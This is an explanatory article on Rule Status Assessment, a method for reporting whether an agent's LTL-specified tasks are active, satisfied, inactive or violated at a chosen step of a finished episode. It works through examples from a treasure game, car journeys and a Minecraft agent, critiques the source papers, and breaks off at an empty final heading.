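# Asking a reinforcement learning agent for the status of its tasks at a chosen moment

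## What it means to ask an agent how its tasks stand

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards and penalties to make a series of decisions. A trained agent may act for hundreds or thousands of moves without help, and a person watching it may want to check at some point which tasks are complete, which are under way, which have not yet come up and which have failed. Explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to make such agents understandable to people, has mostly pursued other questions. *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field's main families of methods and finds none that compares an agent's behaviour with the tasks it ought to complete.

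Treasure Hunt, the paper's own small test game, illustrates the basic terms. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach the treasure chest behind it. At each time step, the agent is in some state (where it stands, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open), takes an action and arrives in a new state. It earns rewards of 50 points for collecting the key, 50 for opening the door and 100 for going to the chest. The agent's policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each available action in every state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. An episode is one run of the game from start to end.

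The reward total is a poor guide to progress. If each reward comes once, a complete episode is worth 200 points. An agent could then average 100 points over many episodes by always opening the door and never reaching the chest, or by completing everything half the time and achieving nothing otherwise.

### Labels, traces and rules

The standard mathematical model of such a game, the Markov decision process, makes the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, but a task like "fetch the key, then open the door" depends on the order of events. The state can be expanded to include the past, but Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) warn in *Live LTL Progress Tracking* that the number of states then tends to explode. Somebody who only wants to follow the agent's progress can avoid this growth by keeping a separate record.

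That record consists of labels, named facts that are true or false at a time step. For the treasure game three will do: "has key", "door open" and "at chest". A labelling function assigns to every state the set of labels that are true in it, and the sequence of these sets over an episode is the trace. Take an episode of seven steps, numbered 0 to 6, in which the agent picks up the key at step 2, opens the door at step 4 and reaches the chest at step 6. If it keeps the key and leaves the door open, the trace is

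{ }, { }, {has key}, {has key}, {has key, door open}, {has key, door open}, {has key, door open, at chest}.

In a simulator, the labels can be a list of known features. Brindise and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that for a self-driving car that works from camera images, another program may have to infer them. Mistakes in the trace carry over to everything built on it. If the labelling function labels a shut door as open, any answer about the door will be wrong too.

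Rules are statements about the trace. They can express tasks, such as reaching the chest, or constraints, such as never letting a battery run flat. In this research, people write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which was first proposed for specifying how concurrent programs should behave. The original version assumes that time never ends, but episodes do end, so the relevant version is LTLf, for finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi define it in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Nearly everything that follows needs only five operators. Each builds a formula out of simpler ones, and the formula is true or false at a given time step.

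| Operator | True at a time step when | On the trace above |
|---|---|---|
| Next (X) | a further step exists and the formula is true there | "next, has key" is true at step 1 and false at step 0 |
| Eventually (F) | the formula is true now or at some later step | "eventually door open" is true at step 0, since the door opens at step 4 |
| Always (G) | the formula is true now and at every later step to the end | "always has key" is false at step 0 and true at step 2 |
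| Until (U) | the second formula is true now or later, and the first is true at every step before that | "door not open until has key" is true at step 0 |
| Implies (→) | the second formula is true, or the first is false | "has key implies eventually door open" is true at step 2, and also at step 0, where there is no key |

The line for "always" shows that a formula has no truth value until we fix the step from which to evaluate it. This starting point, t0, is distinct from t*, the chosen moment the user asks about. "Always has key" fails for the whole episode but holds for the part that begins at step 2, so somebody has to decide which of the two the user meant.

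The end of the episode also affects which formulas are true. At step 6 every "next" formula is false, whatever it contains, because no step follows. If the episode ends before the door has opened, "eventually door open" is false, however close the agent came to opening it. De Giacomo and Vardi also point out that some familiar formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an endless trace, "always eventually door open" requires the door to be open infinitely often, but on a finite trace it only requires the door to be open at the last step.

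A more useful combination puts an implication inside "always", as in the rule that at every step, if the agent has the key, then it eventually opens the door. Brindise and colleagues use this rule in the 2024 paper for the key-and-door task. An episode in which the agent never touches the key satisfies the rule, because the condition never arises. This is logically correct, but to a person watching, a task that never came up is very different from a completed one. Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, proposed Rule Status Assessment partly to distinguish such cases. The method labels every rule as active, satisfied, inactive or violated at each time step.

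### Three questions about the same moment

Suppose the user stops the treasure game at step 3. The agent has the key and has just moved away from the door, which is still shut. The user might ask how the tasks stand, why the agent moved away, or what it will do next. In conversation, "what is going on?" could mean any of these questions, but each calls for different information.

Researchers who study how people supervise machines have already drawn this division. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed that an interface can show an operator three kinds of information: the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions; the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them; and the projected outcome, with its likelihood of success and its uncertainty. *Comparing Levels and Types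 of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) describes these more briefly as what the agent is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next.

A status answers only part of the question of what is going on now. Chen and colleagues count the agent's intentions and proposed actions as part of the current state, but a status contains neither. Brindise and Langbort treat the agent as a black box, and their method needs a trace and a set of rules supplied by people. A status of "under way" for the door task at step 3 means only that the agent has the key and the door is still shut. The agent may not be heading for the door, and its policy may not contain anything one could reasonably call the aim of opening it. A program gives the answer without the agent's involvement, so "asking the agent" is a figure of speech here.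 The phrase is literal only for language-model agents that report their own progress.

A user who wants to know why the agent moved away needs a method that examines the choice of action. Many such methods exist, but they have limits. Baier, Keane and colleagues note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that computing which input features influenced an action may not show how that action serves the agent's long-term objective. Other methods address what the agent will do next. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) describes one that marks the positions a simulated taxi is likely to reach on a map, with stronger colour where the prediction is more certain. Knowing that a task is unfinished does not support such a prediction, because the task's rule specifies only what ought to happen.

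Chen and colleagues hold that these kinds of information are separate aspects of transparency and that an operator does not always need all of them. An operator short of time might manage with the proposed action and the likely outcome. This suggests that a status display is not defective merely because it leaves out reasons. But if the aspects are separate, an experiment in which people benefited from hearing an agent's reasons is weak evidence that they would benefit from a list of statuses. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) tested for this separation with separate questions on the current state of the world and on the prediction of future behaviour.

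### One moment or the whole policy

The literature commonly divides explanations into global and local. *TREX* (2026) describes global methods as explaining the overall patterns of an agent's behaviour and local methods as explaining specific decisions. A status fits this division awkwardly because it is local in concerning a single moment, but it doesn't explain a decision. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain the policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a particular action. In that scheme, a status is closest to the sequence category because it places one moment within the course of an episode.

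A status therefore gives little information about how the agent behaves in general. Both the policy's actions and the environment's responses may depend on chance, so an agent that opened the door in this episode can fail to do so in the next. Finding out what the agent usually does requires collecting statuses over many episodes or using a method designed for that purpose, such as a policy summary, which is a set of clips meant to show the agent's general behavior.

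A program chooses which moments a policy summary shows, whereas the user chooses the moment of a status query. Baier and colleagues describe policy summaries as demonstrating the policy at states identified in advance. Some systems fall between the two. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), users pose queries about the agent's behaviour and the system extracts demonstrations that answer them, so the user decides what to look for and the program finds where it occurs.

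*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) describes a scale of explainability from level 0, where there is no explanation, to level 5, where every behaviour can be explained, including future and hypothetical ones. At level 1, an explanation exists and can be accessed while the system runs. At level 2, the system itself detects behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted. A status at a chosen moment belongs at level 1, so the user has to know when to ask. If an agent loses its key at step 50 and the user asks about step 40, she will get a correct answer but won't learn that the key was lost.

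### Who asks, and of what kind of agent

A developer or an end user might ask an agent how its tasks stand. The developer builds or trains the agent and wants to find out what is wrong with it. The end user supervises the agent or works alongside it, and wants to know whether to wait, step in or do something else. Saulières, however, counts developers among the "end-users" of an explanation. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that developers often need detailed insight they can use to improve the policy, while non-experts can find displays of critical features or states hard to interpret and may be better served by a narrative.

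A developer who finds an explanation clear is also a poor judge of whether an end user will. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants designed end-user explanations for a system that classifies images. To explain the model as a whole, most participants supplied technical information about its training and evaluation, and over half reported statistics such as confusion matrices, which tabulate a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. To explain individual results, 98% of the solutions highlighted parts of the image, often without saying how to interpret the highlighting. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, but developers in that field are surely at least as tempted to hand over whatever their tools produce. Brindise and colleagues (2024) recommend their automatic status answers to users who are "familiar with the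 LTL specifications". Many developers could meet that condition, but it is a lot to expect of an end user.

In this research, a "deployed" agent is generally a trained agent that somebody is running, usually in a simulator. The word doesn't imply, as it does in ordinary speech, that people rely on the agent out in the world. The deployed agent in the 2024 paper, for example, plays Minecraft. "Runtime" can also mislead, since it suggests that the answers arrive while the agent is still acting. The method in that paper requires the full trace, so it can answer only after the episode has ended.

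### What each kind of evidence can establish

Saulières reports that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divide the ways to evaluate an explanation into three groups: with experts on the real task, with lay people, or with formal measures and no people. Work on task status mostly belongs to the third group, and the rest of the field is similar. Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, 55 included a user study.

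Formal definitions, with proofs, can establish that every rule has a status at every step and that an algorithm computes it correctly, but not that the answer helps anyone. A demonstration on a single agent also shows that the program runs and that its output makes sense to the people who built it. Comprehension tests check whether users understand the rules, since a user who misreads a rule will misread its status. Fault-finding experiments measure whether explanations help people discover what is wrong with an agent, which is mainly the developer's concern. Only experiments with end users during a task can show whether an explanation improves their decisions while the agent is working. Studies of language-model agents test the reliability of self-reports by comparing an agent's account of its progress with what it actually did. That problem does not arise in the same form when the status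 is computed from a trace.

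## How a status is computed from a finished episode

Rule Status Assessment (RSA) evaluates a rule on a finished trace from a starting point t0. The status at each step from t0 onward depends on whether the rule is true from t0 and on how long later events could still have changed that result. For example, once the door has opened, "eventually door open" stays true whatever the agent does next. Brindise and Langbort use the moment when the result becomes fixed to separate a task under way from one that is over.

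### The definitions

The arguments of a rule are the smaller formulas that its main operator joins, so "eventually door open" has the single argument "door open". Brindise and Langbort call the trace from some step onwards *arbitrary* for a rule if the rule is true from t0 regardless of the truth of its arguments in that stretch. If the door opens at step 3, the trace from step 4 is arbitrary. For "always has key" no stretch is ever arbitrary, because losing the key at the very last step would still make the rule false. (Read literally, the definition in the body of the paper lets the arguments vary from t0 itself, which hardly any rule could survive. The appendix restates it so that they vary only from some later step, and the proofs use that version.)

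A rule of the form "if A, then B" has A as its *precondition*. Every other rule has a precondition that is trivially true. The rule's main operator determines which case applies, so "always, if has key then eventually door open" has a trivially true precondition despite the "if" inside it.

With these two notions, the status of a rule at step t, evaluated from a starting point t0 no later than t, is:

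- *violated* if the rule is false from t0;
- *active* if the rule is true from t0, its precondition is true from t0, and the trace from t is not arbitrary;
- *satisfied* if the rule is active at t, and either t is the last step or the rule is not active at t + 1;
- *inactive* if the rule is true from t0 but not active at t.

Every rule has at least one status at t, since a rule is either false from t0, which makes it violated, or true from t0, which makes it active or inactive at t. It can also have two, because a rule is both active and satisfied at the last step at which it is active. Brindise and Langbort write in their introduction that each rule gets a unique status, but their query procedure returns any status that fits, and their worked example reads "active and satisfied". Interactive RSA, the algorithm that Brindise and colleagues added in 2024 to choose what to show, tests for "active"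 first and, taken literally, would never return "satisfied". The results in the same paper still mark completed parts as satisfied, so the order of the tests is presumably a mistake. It makes sense to report "satisfied" wherever both apply, because only that word marks the step of completion.

A task can be "inactive" either because it is finished or because nothing has triggered it. Brindise and Langbort illustrate both cases with a robot that collects samples. "Eventually deposit sample" is inactive after the robot has deposited its sample, and "if raining, stop" is inactive in dry weather. A program can tell the two cases apart by checking the stored results for an earlier step at which the task was satisfied, which only a finished task has.

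The rain example works only if the evaluation starts at the step in question, because the definition tests the precondition only at t0. Suppose it is dry at step 0 and raining at step 10. Evaluated from step 0, the rule "if raining, stop" is still inactive at step 10, so the robot can keep driving without violating it. For the rule to apply whenever it rains, its author has to put "always" in front of it, or the user has to move the starting point.

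### From single labels up to the whole rule

The program begins by splitting the rule into a tree. The root is the whole rule, each node's children are its arguments, and the leaves are single labels. For example, "always, if has key then eventually door open", or G(has key → F door open), becomes a tree of five nodes. The root, "always", has one child, the implication. The implication has two children, "has key" and "eventually door open", and the latter has one child, "door open".

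Each operator has a module, a short procedure that computes a node's status from the results for its children. The program runs the modules for the leaves first, for every possible starting point, and stores the output. It moves up to a parent once it has the results for all of that parent's children. For each of the four statuses (active, satisfied, violated and inactive), a module outputs a time set, which contains the steps from t0 to the end at which the node has that status. A parent's module uses only whether a child's "violated" set is empty, meaning that the child is true from a given step, so whether the child was active or inactive doesn't affect the nodes above it.

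If a node is false from t0, its module puts every step into the "violated" set. If the node is true from t0, the modules fill the other sets as follows.

| Main operator | Active | Satisfied | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label, not, and, or | at t0 only | at t0 | at every later step |
| Implication, precondition true at t0 | at t0 only | at t0 | at every later step |
| Implication, precondition false at t0 | never | never | at every step |
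| Next | at t0 and t0 + 1 | at t0 + 1 | at every later step |
| Eventually | from t0 to the first step at which the argument is true | at that step | at every later step |
| Until | from t0 to the first step at which the second argument is true | at that step | at every later step |
| Always | at every step | at the last step | never |

The module for "eventually" goes through the steps from t0 until it finds one at which the argument is true. If it reaches the end of the trace without finding one, the node is violated. The search gives the right sets because the truth of the formula depends on the argument only up to the step that the search finds. After that step, the formula stays true whatever happens in the rest of the trace.

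The table implies that, once t0 is fixed, a node has one of three histories. It is violated at every step, inactive at every step, or active from t0 until it is satisfied and inactive afterwards, so an active node never becomes violated.

To query the results, a user names a node, a starting point and a chosen moment t*, and the program looks up which of the node's sets for that starting point contain t*. The Minecraft episode in the 2024 paper has a trace of 3,400 steps, which allows nearly 5.8 million pairs of starting point and chosen moment for each node. Brindise and Langbort therefore suggest a rough filter, in which the program moves the starting point along the trace and records each starting point at which the node changes to active or violated.

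The paper's bound on the computation is the number of evaluations per node multiplied by the number of nodes at the tree's deepest level. On a trace of n steps, a module runs from up to n starting points and each time examines up to n steps of at most two arguments, which makes at most 2n² evaluations per node. If the root is level 0 and each node has at most two children, the deepest level L has at most 2^L nodes. The product is of order 2^(L+1) · n². Including the levels above the deepest would at most double it. Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the bound, and adding a level to the tree doubles it.

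The 2024 paper gives a different bound, (2n)^(L−1), without a derivation. For 3,400 steps and L = 4, the 2023 formula gives about 370 million evaluations and the 2024 formula about 314 billion. For L = 2, the 2024 formula gives only 6,800. The bounds may differ because the later one covers a single starting point and applies when no results are stored. The program would then have to recompute each child at every step, and each level would multiply the work by 2n. The earlier bound fits the procedure as both papers describe it, so it is safer to use.

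### A five-step episode by hand

Suppose an episode has five steps, numbered 0 to 4. The agent picks up the key at step 1 and opens the door at step 3, and both labels stay true to the end:

{ }, {has key}, {has key}, {has key, door open}, {has key, door open}.

With step 0 as the starting point, the search for "eventually door open" passes over steps 0, 1 and 2 and stops at step 3. The rule is active from step 0 to step 3, satisfied at step 3 and inactive at step 4.

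For "always, if has key then eventually door open", the program must first check whether the implication is true from each of the five steps. It is true from step 0 because the agent has no key then. It is also true from each of steps 1 to 4, because the agent has the key and the door is open at that step or a later one. "Always" therefore holds from step 0, and the rule is active at every step and satisfied at the last.

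Now suppose the agent picks up the key at step 1 as before but never opens the door. "Eventually door open" is false from step 0, so it is violated at all five steps. The "always" rule is also violated at all five steps, because the implication is false from step 1, where the agent has the key and no open door follows. The comparison of the two episodes below reports "satisfied" wherever it overlaps with "active".

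| Step | Door opens at step 3: "eventually door open" | Door opens at step 3: "always" rule | Door never opens: "eventually door open" | Door never opens: "always" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | active | active | violated | violated |
| 1 | active | active | violated | violated |
| 2 | active | active | violated | violated |
| 3 | satisfied | active | violated | violated |
| 4 | inactive (done) | satisfied | violated | violated |

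In the successful episode, the "always" rule is active at step 0, before the agent has the key, and still active at step 3, when the door has just opened. Its status doesn't show when the task came up, so the user has to look further down the tree. From step 1, the implication is satisfied at once, which shows that its condition has been met. Its second part, "eventually door open", evaluated from step 1, is active until the door opens at step 3. A user who stops the episode at step 2 probably wants to know that the agent has the key but hasn't opened the door yet.

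If the agent never touches the key during an episode, all five label sets are empty, yet the "always" rule gets the same statuses as in the successful episode, active up to step 3 and satisfied at step 4. Brindise and Langbort wanted to distinguish a completed task from one that never came up, but for rules of this common form the distinction appears only in the status of the implication inside the rule, which in this episode is inactive from every starting point. Brindise and colleagues seem to overlook this when they describe two of a collection drone's "always" rules, one for a low battery and one for obstacles, as not active at a certain step. By the definitions, an "always" rule can fail to be active only if it is violated, so they presumably mean the implications inside.

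The statuses also depend on what a label records. Suppose the labelling function marks "door open" only at the moment of opening, so that the last set in the successful episode is just {has key}. "Eventually door open" keeps all its statuses. The "always" rule, however, becomes violated at all five steps even though the agent's behavior is the same, because the agent has the key at step 4 and does not open the door again.

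### Hindsight

The two episodes in the table have identical histories up to step 2, when the agent has the key and the door is shut. Yet at that step "eventually door open" is active in one episode and violated in the other, because of what happens at steps 3 and 4. "Active" requires the rule to be true on the whole trace from t0, so a goal is active only if the agent later meets it, and a goal that the agent never meets is violated from the start. RSA's use of "active" therefore differs from ordinary speech, in which a task can be under way and still fail.

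Logical operators settle a rule's status even earlier, as an example in Brindise and Langbort shows. In a hypothetical walk of twelve steps, an agent enters a house at step 8 and washes at a sink at step 11. The rule is that if the agent is eventually inside, it eventually washes. At step 3 the agent is still outdoors and unwashed, but the rule is already inactive. This is because the module for implication only checks whether both parts are true from step 0. They are, since the agent later goes inside and washes, so the rule is satisfied at step 0 and counts as done from then on. Querying the two parts separately gives a more natural picture. Both are active at step 3. At step 9 "eventually inside" is inactive and "eventually washed" is still active, and "eventually washed" is satisfied at step 11.

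The same thing happens in the paper's larger example, which has three hypothetical car journeys of 90 steps each under 21 rules about traffic, safety and fuel. At step 34 of the first journey, the car is low on fuel. The paper reports the rule part "if gas is low, do not reach the goal until the gas station" as satisfied at that step, although the car doesn't get to the gas station until step 44.

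Hindsight does little harm for the purpose Brindise and Langbort had in mind. They call the method a post-hoc diagnostic, and in the yard example they assume that the agent obeys all its rules and ask only which rules matter at which times. But a reinforcement learning agent often breaks its rules, especially early in training, and the method is least informative in those cases, when a developer most needs detail. If a battery drops below 10% at step 50 and at no other time, "battery always above 10%" is violated at every step of the episode. To locate the failure, the developer has to move the starting point along the trace. The rule is violated from every starting point up to step 50 and active from step 51.

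Moving the starting point can also mislead. If "door open" is true only at the moment of opening, and the agent opens the door at step 3 of the successful episode, then "eventually door open" is violated when evaluated from step 4. The status "violated" also doesn't distinguish near misses from total failures. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead matches each part of a task specification to the stretch of the episode in which it applied and gives that stretch a graded score.

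Evaluating the rule only on the trace up to t*, to avoid hindsight, can mark an unfinished task as violated. At step 2 of the successful episode, the door has not yet opened, so "eventually door open" is false on the shortened trace. The rule would therefore be violated at step 2 and satisfied at step 3. With only true and false available, an unfinished task has to count as one or the other. Methods for episodes that are still running add a third value for cases not yet decided.

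### What the proofs cover

Brindise and Langbort prove for each operator that if the time sets of its children are correct, the module returns the sets that the definitions require. Because the program works upwards from the leaves, the sets at the root are also correct. The proofs assume only that the agent produced the trace, so they apply whether the agent is a neural network or a person.

The paper gives inconsistent definitions of "strong release", an operator for conditions that must hold up to and including the step at which something else happens. In its list of operators, which the module follows, the first argument must keep holding, but the formal definition in the appendix swaps the two arguments. If a trace has two steps, with the second argument true at both and the first true only at the last, the formula is true by the appendix's definition, but the module marks it as violated.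 This looks like a notation mix-up, and it doesn't affect the operators in the worked example, but anyone who writes a rule with a release operator should check which argument must keep holding.

A rule's status depends on its wording as well as its meaning. "Always charged" and "not eventually uncharged" are true on exactly the same traces. If the battery lasts, RSA reports "always charged" as active until the end, but it reports "not eventually uncharged" as satisfied at t0 and inactive from then on, because the main operator is "not". Similarly, "if raining, stop" is logically equivalent to "not raining, or stop". When it is dry at t0, the "if" version is inactive throughout, and the "or" version is satisfied at t0. All of these answers are correct by the definitions, so the proofs don't prevent a user from seeing a safety constraint listed as inactive and concluding that it no longer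 applies. The person who writes the rules has to phrase similar rules the same way to make their statuses comparable.

The proofs also take the labels as given. In the car journeys, the rule for left turns uses the labels "want-left-turn" and "near-intersection", but the sample of the trace in the appendix has "want-turn-left" and "intersection-ahead". The paper reports that the implication in this rule is satisfied, so the program presumably had matching names. With the names as printed, the precondition would never be true. The implication would be inactive at every step, as if the occasion for a left turn had never come up, and nothing in the output would reveal the mismatch.

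A status can be correct even if the rules are not the ones that matter. A task that nobody wrote down has no status. Brindise and colleagues assume that the rules come from expert knowledge or from LTL inference, in which a program searches for rules that hold on the agent's past episodes. Inferred rules describe what the agent usually does, so a satisfied status means that it behaved as usual, which may not be what anybody wanted.

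### The trace and the agent's aims

The car journeys also show how easily a status can be mistaken for a motive. In all three, the car slows down and moves one lane to the left at some step. The rule parts satisfied at that step concern a left turn at an intersection and low fuel in the first journey, a merge and a construction zone in the second, and a vehicle ahead that has become dangerously close in the third. Brindise and Langbort conclude that they have identified three situations "causing the same behavior".

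A rule such as "if there is a rain hazard, wipers on" is inactive at that step because its condition is not met, so it cannot have required the car to do anything. The user can rule out such rules, which leaves a handful of the original 21. But if a rule applied and the car complied with it, nothing in the definitions shows that the car acted because of the rule. In the third journey, a car that drifted into the left lane because of faulty steering could produce the same labels and would then get the same statuses.

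The car's apparent intention to turn left in the first journey comes from a label, "want-left-turn", which somebody supplied along with the observable facts. RSA did not find it in the car's behaviour. For a trained neural network, no such label is available unless someone has first used another method to work out what the network is trying to do.

In the treasure game, too, an agent whose door task is active isn't necessarily heading for the door. A violated status also doesn't show that the agent wasn't trying. If an agent heads for the door as directly as it can but runs out of time one move short, its rule is violated from step 0, even though it may have a better policy than an agent that succeeds and just have farther to go.

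Brindise and Langbort acknowledge that their framework does not explain decisions that an agent makes because they are optimal. For reinforcement learning agents, they suggest adding what they call "agent intentionality" by using internals such as the Q function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect after each possible action. The method would then lose the convenience of treating the agent as a black box. The Q function would also show less about the agent's intentions than the term suggests. A high estimate for moving towards the door shows that the agent expects reward in that direction, but the reward might come from something other than the door.

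## Demonstrations of automatic answers at a chosen moment

A user querying the basic version of Rule Status Assessment must name a part of a rule, a starting point and a chosen moment. In the twelve-step walk from Brindise and Langbort, the agent crosses a muddy yard before it enters the house, and another rule is "always, if muddy, do not go inside until wiping off". The agent treads in mud at step 2 and wipes off on a mat at step 5.

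Evaluated from step 0, this rule is active at every step of the walk, so its status does not show at step 3 whether the agent still has to wipe itself. Brindise and Langbort therefore run further queries from step 2, first on the implication inside the rule and then on the implication's second part, "do not go inside until wiping off". The second part is active from step 2 until the agent reaches the mat at step 5. Getting this answer took several queries, and choosing them required knowing when the agent got muddy.

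The rule's tree has seven nodes, and twelve steps allow 78 pairs of starting point and chosen moment, so there are 546 queries about this one rule. Many are useless, such as those starting from step 4, which cover only steps where the agent is never muddy. With Interactive RSA, Brindise and colleagues reduced the input to a chosen moment and a depth, and the program picks the starting points.

### How the starting point passes down the tree

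The program first evaluates every whole rule from the beginning of the episode and prints its status at the chosen moment, t*. It then gives each of the rule's children a starting point that depends on the parent's status. It repeats this level by level until it reaches the chosen depth. Depth 0 gives only the whole rules, depth 1 adds their children, and so on.

| Status of the parent at t* | Starting point for its children | What the children's statuses describe |
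|---|---|---|
| Active | t* | the situation from the chosen moment on |
| Satisfied | t* | the same |
| Inactive, but satisfied at an earlier step t′ | t′ | the situation when the parent was completed |
| Inactive and never satisfied | t* | the situation from the chosen moment on |
| Violated | the parent's own starting point | the situation where the parent's evaluation began |

The choices for active and finished parts are sensible. If a task is under way, the user probably wants to know what is still missing. If it is finished, she may want to know when and how.

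In the earlier five-step episode, the agent picks up the key at step 1 and opens the door at step 3, under the rule "always, if has key then eventually door open". At step 2 the whole rule is active, so the program evaluates the implication from step 2 and finds it satisfied. It also evaluates the implication's two parts from step 2, and finds "has key" satisfied and "eventually door open" active. At depth 2, the user therefore learns that the agent has the key but hasn't yet opened the door, without naming a starting point.

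The automatic query works less well for the muddy yard. The whole rule is active at step 3, so the program evaluates the implication from there. But the label "muddy" is true only at step 2, while the agent stands in the mud. The condition is therefore false at step 3, and the program reports the implication as inactive, as if the rule had never come up. The automatic query misses that the agent still has to wipe itself before going in, which the hand-picked query from step 2 showed. It will miss the same kind of requirement in any rule whose condition is a passing event, unless somebody writes the labels to stay true until the agent has dealt with the event.

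The program's answer can also leave out the step at which an "always" rule is violated. Suppose a battery drops below 10% at step 50 and the user asks about step 20. "Battery always above 10%" is violated, so its child, "battery above 10%", keeps the starting point 0. A single label that is true at its starting point is satisfied there and inactive afterwards. The program therefore reports that the rule is violated and that its only part is inactive and was satisfied at step 0, without mentioning step 50. Starting the child of an "always" rule at the first step where it is false would be more useful, and the program could find that step in the stored results.

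The printed algorithm also mistakenly empties the list of children each time it moves to another rule, so only the last rule's children would reach the next level. The actual program presumably doesn't do this, since the published results include the parts of several rules at once, but anyone who reimplements the method from the paper will have to move the line that empties the list.

### Five moments in a Minecraft episode

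Brindise and colleagues tried Interactive RSA on an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent came from *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, in which Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained models to play from online videos of people playing. The models act 20 times a second, so the episode's 3,400 steps took just under three minutes of play. The program checked five rules.

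| Short name | Rule |
|---|---|
| Crafting table | no wooden or stone pickaxe up to and including the step at which the agent has a crafting table |
| Planks | no wooden pickaxe until the agent has planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | no cobblestone until the agent has a wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | no stone pickaxe until the agent has cobblestone and a stick |
| Ore | eventually iron ore or coal |

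The crafting-table rule, "no pickaxe release crafting table", uses the "release" operator, which the 2024 paper defines with its arguments in the reverse of the usual order. In standard LTL, "A release B" means that B must hold up to and including the step at which A becomes true. In the paper's table, A must hold until B becomes true. Anyone who copies the rule into a standard tool would be requiring the agent to have a crafting table from the start up to and including the first step without a pickaxe. That is step 0, when the agent has neither, so the rule would be violated for the whole episode. *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, by Brindise and colleagues, uses the standard order.

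The researchers queried the episode at steps 400, 450, 550, 600 and 1,000 with a depth of 3. A query took 2.45 seconds on average. In the results below, "done" means a rule is inactive because it was satisfied earlier. The published figure omits some of the middle rules at steps 400 and 450, but it can be inferred that they were active from the steps at which they were later completed.

| Rule | Step 400 | Step 450 | Step 550 | Step 600 | Step 1,000 |
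|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | active | done at 440 | done at 440 | done at 440 | done at 440 |
| Planks | active | active | done at 542 | done at 542 | done at 542 |
| Wooden pickaxe | active | active | active | done at 592 | done at 592 |
| Stone pickaxe | active | active | active | active | done at 885 |
| Ore | active | active | active | active | active |

At step 400 the agent has neither a pickaxe nor a crafting table. The program reports the no-pickaxe part of the crafting-table rule as satisfied and the crafting-table part as "violated". By step 450 the rule is done, and its parts now start from step 440, when the agent got the table. At step 550 the planks rule is done too, and the researchers comment that a wooden pickaxe is now possible.

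The program's answer is fullest at step 600. The agent got its wooden pickaxe at step 592. The stone-pickaxe rule is still active, so the program evaluates the rule's parts from step 600. "Cobblestone and stick" is violated. One level down, "cobblestone" is violated and "stick" is satisfied, so the user can see that the agent lacks only cobblestone. At step 1,000, the stone-pickaxe rule is done and "iron ore or coal" is violated, so the agent has neither yet.

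"Violated" is a misleading word for these cases. For a whole rule, it means that the agent fails the task somewhere in the episode, but for "cobblestone" at step 600 it means only that the agent has none at that moment, which is normal during a task. Both meanings follow from the definition, since a single label counts as violated whenever it is false at its starting point. A user who sees a red mark next to "cobblestone" could easily think that something has gone wrong.

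The answer for step 1,000 also includes information from step 885. The stone-pickaxe rule was completed at that step, so its parts describe what the agent had then. The comment in the figure reads "Stone pickaxe possible", but the statuses do not show whether the agent still has the cobblestone 115 steps later. The agent might have used it, perhaps to make the pickaxe, and no rule checks whether the agent ever makes one.

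The ore goal is active at all five moments. Because RSA evaluates a rule on the whole trace, the agent must have found iron ore or coal after step 1,000. If it hadn't, all five answers would be "violated". The paper doesn't mention when the agent found the ore.

Baker and colleagues explain that players make crafting tables from planks, so an agent that makes a table by step 440 must have had planks by then. Yet the planks rule is satisfied only at step 542. The comment beside that answer is "Have planks and stick", so the rule in the program may have also required a stick, although the printed version names only planks. Or the labels may record only the agent's inventory and have missed planks that went straight into the table. Either way, a user would have to know how to make a crafting table to notice the discrepancy.

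### Whether the Minecraft agent learned by reinforcement

Brindise and colleagues present the Minecraft episode as one of two experiments on reinforcement learning agents, but they do not specify which Video PreTraining model they used, and only some of these models learned by reinforcement. The basic model learned by behavioural cloning, that is, by predicting what a human player would do next. Baker and colleagues then refined some versions with more human play and others with rewards for collecting the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe.

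OpenAI's *Video-Pre-Training* (2022), the project's public code page, offers nine sets of model weights. Six were trained by cloning alone, and three were also trained with reinforcement learning. The agent's speed in the demonstration makes it unlikely that some of these models were used. The basic model could make a crafting table but got no further, averaging only 0.19 tables per hour of play. Additional training on videos of the early game made it more productive but added no new skills. A version that had cloned people building houses made wooden and stone tools, as did the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

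The agent in the demonstration had a wooden pickaxe at step 592, while proficient human players take a median of 1,390 actions to make wooden tools. This speed suggests that the agent was one of the reward-trained versions, which OpenAI describes as good at "progressing through the tech tree quickly". It could still have been the house-building version, particularly since a single episode can be fast by luck.

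The statuses are equally correct in either case, but the paper demonstrates Interactive RSA only on the Minecraft agent. If that agent learned by cloning alone, the paper does not demonstrate automatic answers at a chosen moment for an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

### Decisions behind an automatic answer

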